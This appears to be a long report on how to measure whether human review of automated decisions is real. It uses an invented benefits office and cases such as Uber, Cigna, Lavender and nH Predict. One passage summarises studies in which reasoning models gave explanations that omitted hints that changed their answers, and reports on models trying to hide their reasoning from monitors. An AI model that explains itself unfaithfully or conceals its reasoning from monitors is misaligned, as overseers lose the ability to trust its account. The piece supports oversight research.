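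6. Compare the two accounts with each other and with the logs. Have a second assessor repeat some of the cases, to see how much the results depend on who does the scoring.

Some AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so a mismatch in the rerun doesn't prove that the record is wrong. This is one reason to store the original output. An interviewer also shouldn't hold it against reviewers if they can't remember the case. A reviewer who has the file open and still can't say which rule applied is more worrying.

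The test yields four measures. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | Share of sampled decisions whose record holds every required item | 90 of 100 |
| Successful reconstructions | Share that the assessor reconstructed from the records alone, with nothing in the interview to contradict the account | 72 of 100 |
| Time to reconstruct | Median working time for the successful cases, reported alongside the number of failures | 25 minutes |
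| Decisions the owner could have changed | Share whose named decision maker had the information, the authority and a working way to change the outcome before it took effect | 55 of 100 |

The gap between 90 and 72 comes from 18 records that were formally complete but gave only "criteria not met" as the reason. The last result is the most troubling because in 30 cases the letters had already gone to the printer when the reviewer signed, so a change would have come too late. In another 15, the named owner was a team leader who never opened the file.

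The count must include all 100 decisions, even those whose files have vanished. Otherwise, an office could improve its median time by giving up on difficult cases. The results are still rough, because a reconstruction rate of 72% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If each of the five reviewers handled 20 of the cases, the margin for one reviewer is about 20 points, which is far too wide to rank them.

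The legal paper *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. The reconstruction test partly avoids this problem by using internal logs and interviews. An outside auditor should draw the sample, because an office that chose its own cases could pick its best ones. A high score would not show that the decisions were right, since the office might perfectly reconstruct all 170 wrong refusals.

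### Scoring tracing in automated driving

The fourth measure comes closest to the tracing condition, which requires both understanding and responsibility in one person. Researchers on automated driving have tried to turn this condition into a score. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio began with a proximity scale, which orders human reasons by how close they are to the vehicle's actions. A driver's wish to turn left is close, while society's wish for safe roads is distant. Calvert recounts that he and his colleagues extended the scale to include the vehicle and its surroundings. They then proposed a "cascade" model, which breaks the driving system into its components and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The model produces a score for the presence of such control over the system.

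Scoring everyone involved is useful because the person nearest the controls may be the wrong one to assess. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) use the term "nominal responsibility" for the position of drivers who are expected, by law and by the manufacturer, to take over in an emergency but often can't.

An office that borrows the idea has to be careful about how it combines the scores. Suppose it rates people from 0 to 5. The supplier's engineer gets 5 for understanding the system and 1 for accepting responsibility for its refusals, while the reviewer gets 1 and 5. The average on each count is a respectable 3, yet nobody meets both requirements. It would be better to take each person's lower score and then the highest of those:

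T = max over people of min(understanding, responsibility)

Here T is 1, which correctly indicates a gap. The ratings are still judgements, and giving them as numbers can make them look more exact than they are.

### Uber's driver deactivations

Uber's disputes with its drivers show how evidence of human review can fail. Four drivers lost their accounts between 2018 and 2020 over alleged fraud and argued that software alone had made the decisions. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud, which employees on a specialised risk team then investigated under internal protocols. It said two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed, and a third investigated if they disagreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and, according to the law firm De Clercq, found "meaningful human intervention".

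In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four. *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie* (Zwenne, 2023) quotes the court's reasoning on proof. The drivers had to show that the decisions were solely automated, but Uber had a heavier duty to substantiate its denial because it held most of the information about any human involvement. Uber did not meet that duty. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

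The court ruled this way partly because Uber had not made clear its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, adds that Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also mentions a lack of examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based their decision on that conversation.

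The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. The interview showed what had happened in this driver's case, while the two-person rule and the protocols only described how reviews were supposed to work. It is still fairly weak evidence, since an employee can hold an interview after making up their mind. A reconstruction test would also check whether anything the driver said could have saved the account.

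Uber's reviewers may have checked the other three files carefully and left no trace. The judgment does not rule this out, and Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes". But a court would find it hard to distinguish such a review from no review.

The court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the company had to disclose the factors it had considered and their weights at an aggregate level. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act has since provided for a right to explanation for many decisions based on high-risk systems, including those a person makes with the system's help. Uber was slow to comply with the 2023 ruling,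 and Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports a later penalty of €584,000.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began when a French human rights association complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The trade publication PPC Land places the conduct between 2018 and 2022.

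Uber denies that permanent deactivations were automated (Reuters, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026) and will appeal (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). The regulator says the violations have stopped (Hennis, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026), and Uber says people now take part in these decisions.

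In 2023 Uber had a review process but could not prove that it was real. The 2026 fine concerns decisions that, according to the regulator, had no reviewer at all. Some of these were temporary blocks on drivers. In 2021 the District Court had assumed that the blocks were automatic but thought they had no lasting effect, because drivers regained access once they contacted Uber. The regulators took them more seriously because a blocked driver can't earn.

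The benefits office could make the same mistake. If its system automatically suspends payments while a reviewer considers the case, claimants lose money before anyone has decided the case. A sample of signed refusals would miss those suspensions, so the test should start from stopped payments as well as refusal letters.

### What records miss

Reviewers who must give reasons for 2,000 decisions a month will reuse phrases. Some repetition is harmless, because many claims fail for the same reason. An auditor can test whether the reasons contain any information about the case by giving an assessor one written reason and five files and asking which file it belongs to. If assessors do no better than the 20% expected from guessing, the reasons could have come from any case.

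Click logs have a similar weakness. They can show that a reviewer opened the hospital letter, but not whether the reviewer read it or thought about it. Reviewers who know that the office counts opened documents can open every document without looking at it.

Explanations written by the AI system are more misleading because they are fluent and specific. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that left it out tended to be longer, so detail does not make an explanation more reliable.

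Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found the problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then reversed the question. Models sometimes answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning in 0.04%. These rates differ too much to assume a single rate for AI explanations.

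Written reasoning can also be more trustworthy when a model needs it to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models in this situation struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. A routine benefits refusal may be too simple for the model to need written reasoning. All of these models are now old, so the office would have to test its own. For example, if the system attributes a refusal to high income, the office can lower the income in a copy of the file and run it again. If the system still refuses, and approves the claim only when the gap in the work record is also removed, its explanation was at best incomplete.

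Reviewers can also have an AI system write *their* reasons. The text would then mention the right payslips and dates and pass the matching exercise, but it would not show that the reviewer had thought about the claim. The records should identify who or what wrote the reasons, and the interview becomes more important.

### When the trail leads to the wrong person

Good records make it easy to find the person who signed, who may then be blamed for a failure even if they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system.

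One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators misjudged the state of the reactor partly because a panel light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve had stuck open. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are a more extreme example of an operator without control. Calvert and colleagues attribute them to faulty sensors and to poor design and testing of a new automatic control system. A record of who was at the controls would have traced the crashes to the pilots, who did not know that the system was installed.

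When the benefits office traces a wrong refusal, it finds the reviewer who made it. The case file records the reviewer's name, the time and the reasons, so the office can reprimand the reviewer and close the matter. But the hospital letter may have been missing because a manager decided not to pay for scanning, or the reviewer may have had only two minutes because someone else set the caseload. Those decisions would also have caused the error, and the case file usually doesn't record them.

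The office can guard against this by recording such choices as carefully as it records refusals, including who set the caseload, who approved each version of the system and who knew about its faults. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the investigator should list everyone who could have prevented it and what each person knew at the time. The office should not name anyone as the owner of a decision they could not have changed. In the invented sample, this rule would remove the named owner from 45 of the 100 refusals, and the office would have to find out who, if anyone, controlled them.

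## Whether a person has time to step in

In the invented reconstruction test, reviewers signed 30 of the 100 refusals too late to change the letter. The way to measure whether people have enough time depends on what they oversee. Someone who watches a running system must stop it before it does harm, so the measure is intervention time, which runs from the first sign of a problem until a human action takes effect. Someone who signs individual decisions needs enough time with each file, so the measure is review time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) similarly separates AI that controls a continuous process, such as a car parking itself, from AI that decides separate cases, such as whether a warehouse should reorder an item. The benefits office needs both measures, because its reviewers sign claims one by one while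 its payment system runs all day.

### Adding up the intervention time

Intervention time is a sum:

intervention time = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect

The person is in time only if this sum is shorter than the time from the first sign of the problem to the harm. Suppose an update makes the benefits system suspend valid payments. The first odd figure appears on a dashboard at 9:00, and the day's payment file goes to the bank at 16:00, so the staff have seven hours.

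| Step | Ordinary day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the odd figure | 60 minutes | 240 minutes, because the analyst is on leave |
| Understand the cause | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Decide to stop the system | 45 minutes | 90 minutes, because only one manager may approve it |
| Enter the stop command | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait for the system to stop and restore the payments | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
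| Total | 4 hours | 8 hours 15 minutes |

An office that timed only the stop command would report a delay of five minutes, but most of the delay comes before anyone touches the controls. The office could easily remove some of it by letting the analyst pause the system first and explain afterwards. Herrmann treats such a pause, after which the system resumes, as the simplest kind of intervention. The office could also send the payment file later in the day, which would give the staff more time but make every claimant wait longer for their money.

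*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests of two cars that warned the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane. A driver who waited for the warning would have had almost no chance to react in time, however well trained. The driver could still watch the road and act without a warning, but then the warning adds nothing to human control.

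### Why averages mislead

If nine faults in ten go like the ordinary day and the tenth goes like the bad day, the average intervention takes less than four and a half hours. That is well within the seven-hour limit, yet one fault in ten leaves claimants without money. The office should therefore report the 90th or 95th percentile of intervention times, along with the share of interventions that came too late.

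It should time whole interventions to get this figure. Adding up the times for the slowest tenth of cases at each step usually gives too high a total, because the analyst and the manager are rarely both away. If the same cause slows every step, such as a fault on a Sunday night, the total may be about right.

Research on automated driving has the best data on how much these times vary. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues caution that collisions depend on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep,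 and that their averages cannot establish how much time is safe.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency handovers from car to driver. They had 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the car until it asked them to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers wanted designers to allow for the whole range instead of the mean or median.

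People take longer to respond when they have more time, so a slow response is not always a failure. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so, and suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat.

A person who steps in needs time to deal with the situation as well as time to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended allowances of 5 to 15 seconds between the warning and the limit of what the system can handle. In the studies that could be compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended allowance left another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. More time improves outcomes only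 up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Office staff may likewise learn to ignore alerts that go off at the slightest irregularity.

Driver takeover times in seconds do not apply to office work, but measuring the time to step in requires deciding when timing starts and stops in both settings. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analyses 6,206 of them in detail. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off, so the switch-off time in the log was often later than the start of the driver's action.

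In 2,031 events, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover. A car that is closing in will usually keep doing so until the brakes take effect, so these figures do not show that people drove worse than the system. They show why the time needed to step in must include the time an action takes to have an effect.

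### Unannounced drills

An office that has never had to stop its system has no intervention times to report, so it has to stage some faults. A team from outside the operations staff could pick random times, including evenings and the hour before the payment file is sent, and feed made-up claims with a visible fault into the live system. It would record when someone noticed the fault, identified the cause, decided what to do and entered the stop command, and when the made-up payments stopped. Recording when the payments stopped is essential because a system may accept a stop command without carrying it out. The team also needs a way to call off the drill if a real fault occurs.

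Staff should not know the date of a drill in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about one second faster the next time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Frequent or announced drills would therefore make the office look quicker than it is. The office should report each person's first drill separately and spread the drills across shifts.

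The office must also count the drills in which nobody reacts. Zhang and colleagues note that driving studies left out participants who never responded, which made the mean reaction times too short. Not responding is the most serious failure in a drill, and excluding it as missing data would make the results look better than they are.

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the staff stop the system in time in all of 30 drills. If they really failed 9.5% of the time, they would still have about a 5% chance of such a run, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the office therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. For *n* drills without a failure, the upper limit is

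1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The office would need 59 drills without a failure to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. At one a week, 299 drills would take almost six years, and the system would have changed long before then. The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real faults. Drills are better for finding a bad arrangement than for certifying a good one, since three failures in the first ten would be enough reason to change the arrangement.

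### How much time reviewers have

For case-by-case review, the office can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time before anyone looks at a log. Its five reviewers each have 120 hours a month for claims, or 36,000 minutes in total. Divided among 10,000 claims, that is 3.6 minutes per claim. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, the reviewers can read 2,400 files, or 24% of the total. Reading all 10,000 would take 21 reviewers, and no training or change to the screen layout would let five do it.

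The office could divide the time unequally. Reading all 1,000 recommended refusals would take 250 hours and leave about 2.3 minutes for each recommended grant. That might be sensible, because a wrong refusal leaves someone without money, but it depends on how many of the recommended grants are wrong. In any case, the office could not truthfully say that a person had read every file.

The arithmetic shows the most review that time allows, but reviewers may do much less, so the office also needs to record how long they spend on each claim. For those records to be meaningful, the software should add up separate visits to the same file, leave out long idle periods, and mark claims that a reviewer approved as a batch.

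### Reading the distribution of review times

An average of 3.6 minutes could come from giving every claim about the same attention. It could also come from spending 27 minutes on each recommended refusal and one minute on each recommended grant. To tell these apart, the office has to break the times down, beginning with the difficulty of the claim. It could have experienced staff read a sample of files without a recommendation and time them, then compare those times with the log. These figures are invented:

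| Type of claim | Share of claims | Average careful reading | Average logged review | Reviews under one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, no special circumstances | 60% | 8 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 28% |
| Several employers or irregular income | 30% | 20 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 27% |
| Irregular income and a possible exception, such as illness | 10% | 42 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 29% |

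The hardest claims take about five times as long to read as the easiest, but reviewers spend only about a quarter more time on them. They are just as likely to sign a hard claim within a minute as an easy one. Reviewers who were studying the files would slow down on long, complicated ones, so their failure to do so is more worrying than the low average review time. The office should sort claims into difficulty categories by the contents of the file. If it used the system's confidence score, it would miss the hard claims that the system wrongly rates as easy.

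Differences between reviewers are harder to interpret. A reviewer who takes 50 seconds when colleagues take four minutes may be careless, know the rules very well, or be assigned the simplest claims. Comparing reviewers only on claims of similar difficulty accounts for the last possibility. To distinguish carelessness from skill, the office needs cases whose right answer it already knows.

Changes in review time over the day or month can have little to do with the individual reviewer. If reviews of equally difficult claims take four minutes in the morning but one minute after 16:00, the reviewers are probably tired or trying to clear a queue. A sharp drop in review time just before the end of the month suggests that a manager has set a target.

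### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from the internal records of the health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

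PXDX flagged tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The average of 1.2 seconds per case therefore doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for about a second. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

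Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But it declined to elaborate and did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

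Whatever purpose the company gives for the system, a doctor cannot read a patient's record and form a medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. The figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, since a simple mismatch may often be a good reason not to pay. One refusal that proved wrong was for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna's letter said was not "medically necessary". Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the patient's record and decided that the test had been medically necessary.

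### Lavender's 20 seconds

The evidence on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, is weaker, though the stakes are much higher. In April 2024, six unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that the army had used Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected militants. At one point it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* quotes a user who said they spent "20 seconds" on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". An account quoted by Longreads (2024) says those seconds were only for confirming that the target was male.

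According to the officers' account in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), the military knew that the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. If the officers are right about the check, it could not have caught the most important error, even if someone had spent two minutes on it, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would still pass.

The IDF, Israel's military, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

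The IDF's reply concerns what analysts must do, while the officers described what they say happened. Both could be accurate if officers ignored the directives. Meyer could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate, whereas the Cigna figure came from company records. A log of when analysts opened the underlying intelligence, and for how long, would be much better evidence than either side has published.

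### What review time can prove

A very short review time can rule out real review only if the decision required more reading than anyone could do in that time. A reviewer may need just 20 seconds to see that a claimant has applied to the wrong office, and a reviewer who studied the file yesterday may need only a moment to sign the decision today. The office should set a different minimum plausible time for each type of claim and count earlier visits to the file.

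A long review time proves much less than a short one, because the reviewer may have taken a phone call, struggled with slow software or spent ten minutes on the form that the office requires for an override. Where the office sets a minimum time, an auditor can also check how review times are distributed. If the minimum is five minutes and hundreds of reviews end within ten seconds of it, regardless of how difficult the claim is, many reviewers are probably just waiting for the minimum to pass.

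Reviewers can also spend the time looking for facts that support the recommendation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The experiment shows that expertise does not remove automation bias, but it does not show whether more time would have reduced it.

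### Does more time reduce automation bias?

Some experiments suggest that having more time helps people avoid following an AI system's mistakes. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' results with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People who had more time were better at moving away from its wrong predictions. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the system had low confidence. Together with an explanation, the extra time improved decisions in cases where the system was unsure and wrong.

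Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a forced wait in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to wait before they saw the AI system's recommendation, some had to decide for themselves first, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than showing the recommendation with an explanation did. Participants liked them less, and the pooled result does not show how much of the benefit came from waiting.

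A more recent experiment with specialists had less encouraging results. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2025). The advice improved their performance overall, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

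The results suggest that extra time helps most when people use it to form their own view, and that removing time pressure will not eliminate automation bias. None of these tasks closely resembles a fifteen-minute reading of a benefits file, so the office should run its own comparison. It could take refusals it already knows to be right or wrong, randomly give reviewers four or fifteen minutes for each, and count the wrong refusals they catch and the correct ones they overturn. If reviewers catch no more errors with the longer time, hiring sixteen more of them would add expense without solving the problem.

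## Whether a person can override the system, and does

More time with a file helps the claimant only if a reviewer who finds an error can change the decision and is willing to. If nobody at an office ever overrides the system, the override button may be broken, managers may punish disagreement, reviewers may not be checking the decisions, or the system may nearly always be right. The override rate is zero in each case, so the office should test whether reviewers can override the system before it counts how often they do.

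### Testing the power to override

A tester should log in to a test copy of the system with an ordinary reviewer's account and try to approve a claim that the system recommends refusing. A list of permissions is no substitute, because it shows only what the software is supposed to allow. The test should include claims where a hidden restriction is most likely, such as very large ones or ones the system has flagged for suspected fraud.

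The tester should also find out which kinds of change are possible. For AI that decides separate cases, Herrmann orders interventions by the mental effort they take. The easiest is to reject an output until new information arrives. A person can also change the decision in the current case, change the data or thresholds behind it, or change the rules for some types of future case. A benefits reviewer who can only reject the system's refusal cannot pay the claimant who was in hospital, and one who can grant the claim helps only that claimant. If the system treats every hospital stay as an unexplained gap, somebody has to be able to change that rule, and the tester should find out who can and how long it takes.

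An override also has to last. The office can list the overrides from three months ago and check what each claimant received. An overnight update may have restored the system's recommendation, or a supervisor may have reversed the reviewer. Supervisors are sometimes right to do that, so the office should record their reasons. It should also compare how often they reverse overrides in each direction. If supervisors reverse 40% of changes from refusal to grant and almost none from grant to refusal, reviewers will soon learn that overriding a refusal is unwelcome.

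Overrides can also burden the reviewer. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a form that takes twelve minutes. With 3.6 minutes available per claim, each override uses up the time for more than three claims. Reviewers who caught all 200 wrong refusals would spend 40 hours a month on forms, and their backlog would make them look like the slowest staff.

The cost matters most in doubtful cases. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a refusal is wrong, *v* the value the reviewer places on correcting a wrong refusal, and *c* the trouble of overriding. A reviewer who weighs these will override only if

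q × v > c, or q > c/v

If overriding takes twice as much effort, the reviewer therefore has to be twice as sure before doing it. Some effort is justified, because requiring a second signature can prevent favouritism or bribery. The office can measure the form's effect by dropping it for a random half of the claims for a month. If reviewers override more often without the form, it was discouraging them. Experienced staff can then reread the extra overrides to see whether they were right.

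To find out how disagreeing with the system affects people's careers, an auditor needs to see the performance targets and appraisal forms, and to interview current and former staff. Logging in and testing the system will not reveal this.

### The one per cent target for nH Predict

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with similar ones in a database of six million. A case manager gathered the records, ran the tool and recommended either more care or an end to payment, and a company physician made the final decision. Formally, both the case manager and the physician could depart from the prediction.

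Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022 the case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted, and in 2023 within 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even when the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, justified the extra days. NaviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch. She said it was for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

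The target applied to totals. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. A case manager could still ask for more time for any patient, but would have to make up for it with other patients. An association of nursing homes told the Senate that the tool predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days longer. Under the 2023 target, those 16 extra days would use up the whole allowance for 1,600 predicted days, or more than 90 patients at 17 days each.

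Case managers who asked for a longer stay anyway had to convince the physician. In 2021 staff complained that physicians were cutting off patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers Ross and Herman interviewed said the company turned down most of their requests for longer stays. Managers asked whether employees who kept making these requests needed retraining.

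UnitedHealth said NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth said the target was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone on it alone. A senior manager said that the company had not known about the complaint about unread reports and that it trained its physicians to read every document.

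The documents are good evidence that the target existed, and the company's reply does not deny it. The evidence on discipline is weaker because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. But a measure can change behaviour even if it is not the only one. The company gave staff a month-by-month breakdown of their results against the 1% line, and it is hard to see how they could have ignored it. Several former employees thought the tool itself was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which also makes allegations about appeals, has since forced the company to hand over internal information. The most useful figures would be the share of requests for longer stays that physicians granted before and after each tightening of the target.

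A test of the software would have missed all this. Case managers could enter a request for more days, and physicians could approve it.

### Three offices and their override rates

Once reviewers can override the system without being penalized, the office can check whether they do so at the right times. The override rate is easy to take from the log, but it is a misleading measure of this, as three invented offices show. Each office receives 1,000 recommended refusals. Offices A and B have the same mediocre system, which gets 200 of them wrong. The reviewers at Office A read the files, while those at Office B pick 60 refusals at random and change them. Office C has a much better system, which gets only 10 wrong.

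| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals recommended | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Refusals that reviewers changed | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals among those changed | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct refusals among those changed | 10 | 48 | 2 |
| **Override rate** | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| **Detection rate** | 25% | 6% | 80% |
| **False-override rate** | 1.25% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Wrong refusals that still went out | 150 | 188 | 2 |

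By override rate, A and B look equally independent, and C looks like a rubber stamp. In fact C's reviewers catch four errors in five, and B's catch no more than a dice roll would. The reason is that the override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false-override rate)

For Office A, that is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.06. The log records only the total, which infinitely many combinations of the other three figures could produce. The detection rate minus the false-override rate is a better summary of the reviewers' judgement, because it is zero for anyone who overrides at random, however often they do it. The difference is nearly 24 percentage points at Office A, zero at B and almost 80 at C.

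Office B would make fewer mistakes without its reviewers. The system alone makes 200 mistakes, but after review there are 236, made up of 188 wrong refusals and 48 wrong grants. Because the reviewers prevent 12 wrong refusals but add 48 wrong grants, their work could be justified only if a wrong refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrong grant. It may be, since a wrong refusal can leave someone without rent money. Even then, the office could do better by reading some files.

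The quickest way to tell A from B is to have experienced staff reread the 60 overridden files, which takes about 15 hours at 15 minutes each. They would find that 50 of the overrides were right at A and only 12 at B. Rereading 100 of the files that reviewers left alone would not reliably separate them, because about 16 would be wrong at A and 20 at B, and chance could easily account for a gap that small. But that sample would quickly distinguish C, where it would probably contain no errors. It can also be used to estimate the detection rate. If 16% of the 940 refusals that A left alone are wrong, A's reviewers missed about 150 errors and caught 50, a detection rate of 25%.

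Checking only the overrides does not show how many errors reviewers missed. At Office A, 83% of overrides were correct, but reviewers missed three in four errors. They might have had doubts about another hundred refusals and let them stand because of the twelve-minute form. A high share of correct overrides can mean that reviewers have good judgement or that they object only when certain.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

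Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A clerk could accept or reject the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks overrode just under one result in 100. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. *Profiling the unemployed* (HIIG, 2018), by the same author, Jędrzej Niklas, adds that the rules made a profile difficult to change.

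Many clerks treated the tool's answer as final, some made it one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who wanted a different profile might not have needed an override, because part of the score came from an interview in which the clerk matched each reply to a fixed list of answers. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options, and choosing a different one could change the score without any disagreement appearing in the log.

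The ministry had reason to like a low override rate, because it credited the algorithm with greatly reducing the differences between individual employees' decisions. Equal treatment matters to people who would otherwise depend on a clerk's mood, but consistent decisions can still be bad ones if the formula is poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, found that officials had adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without any statistical analysis of people's needs or job prospects. Officials later quietly changed the shares to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed.

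If someone's profile changed when their circumstances hadn't, at least one of the two profiles was not the most suitable. The share of people affected by the adjustment was at least ten times the share affected by clerks' overrides in those early statistics. The officials who set the formula held most of whatever control humans had over the profiles.

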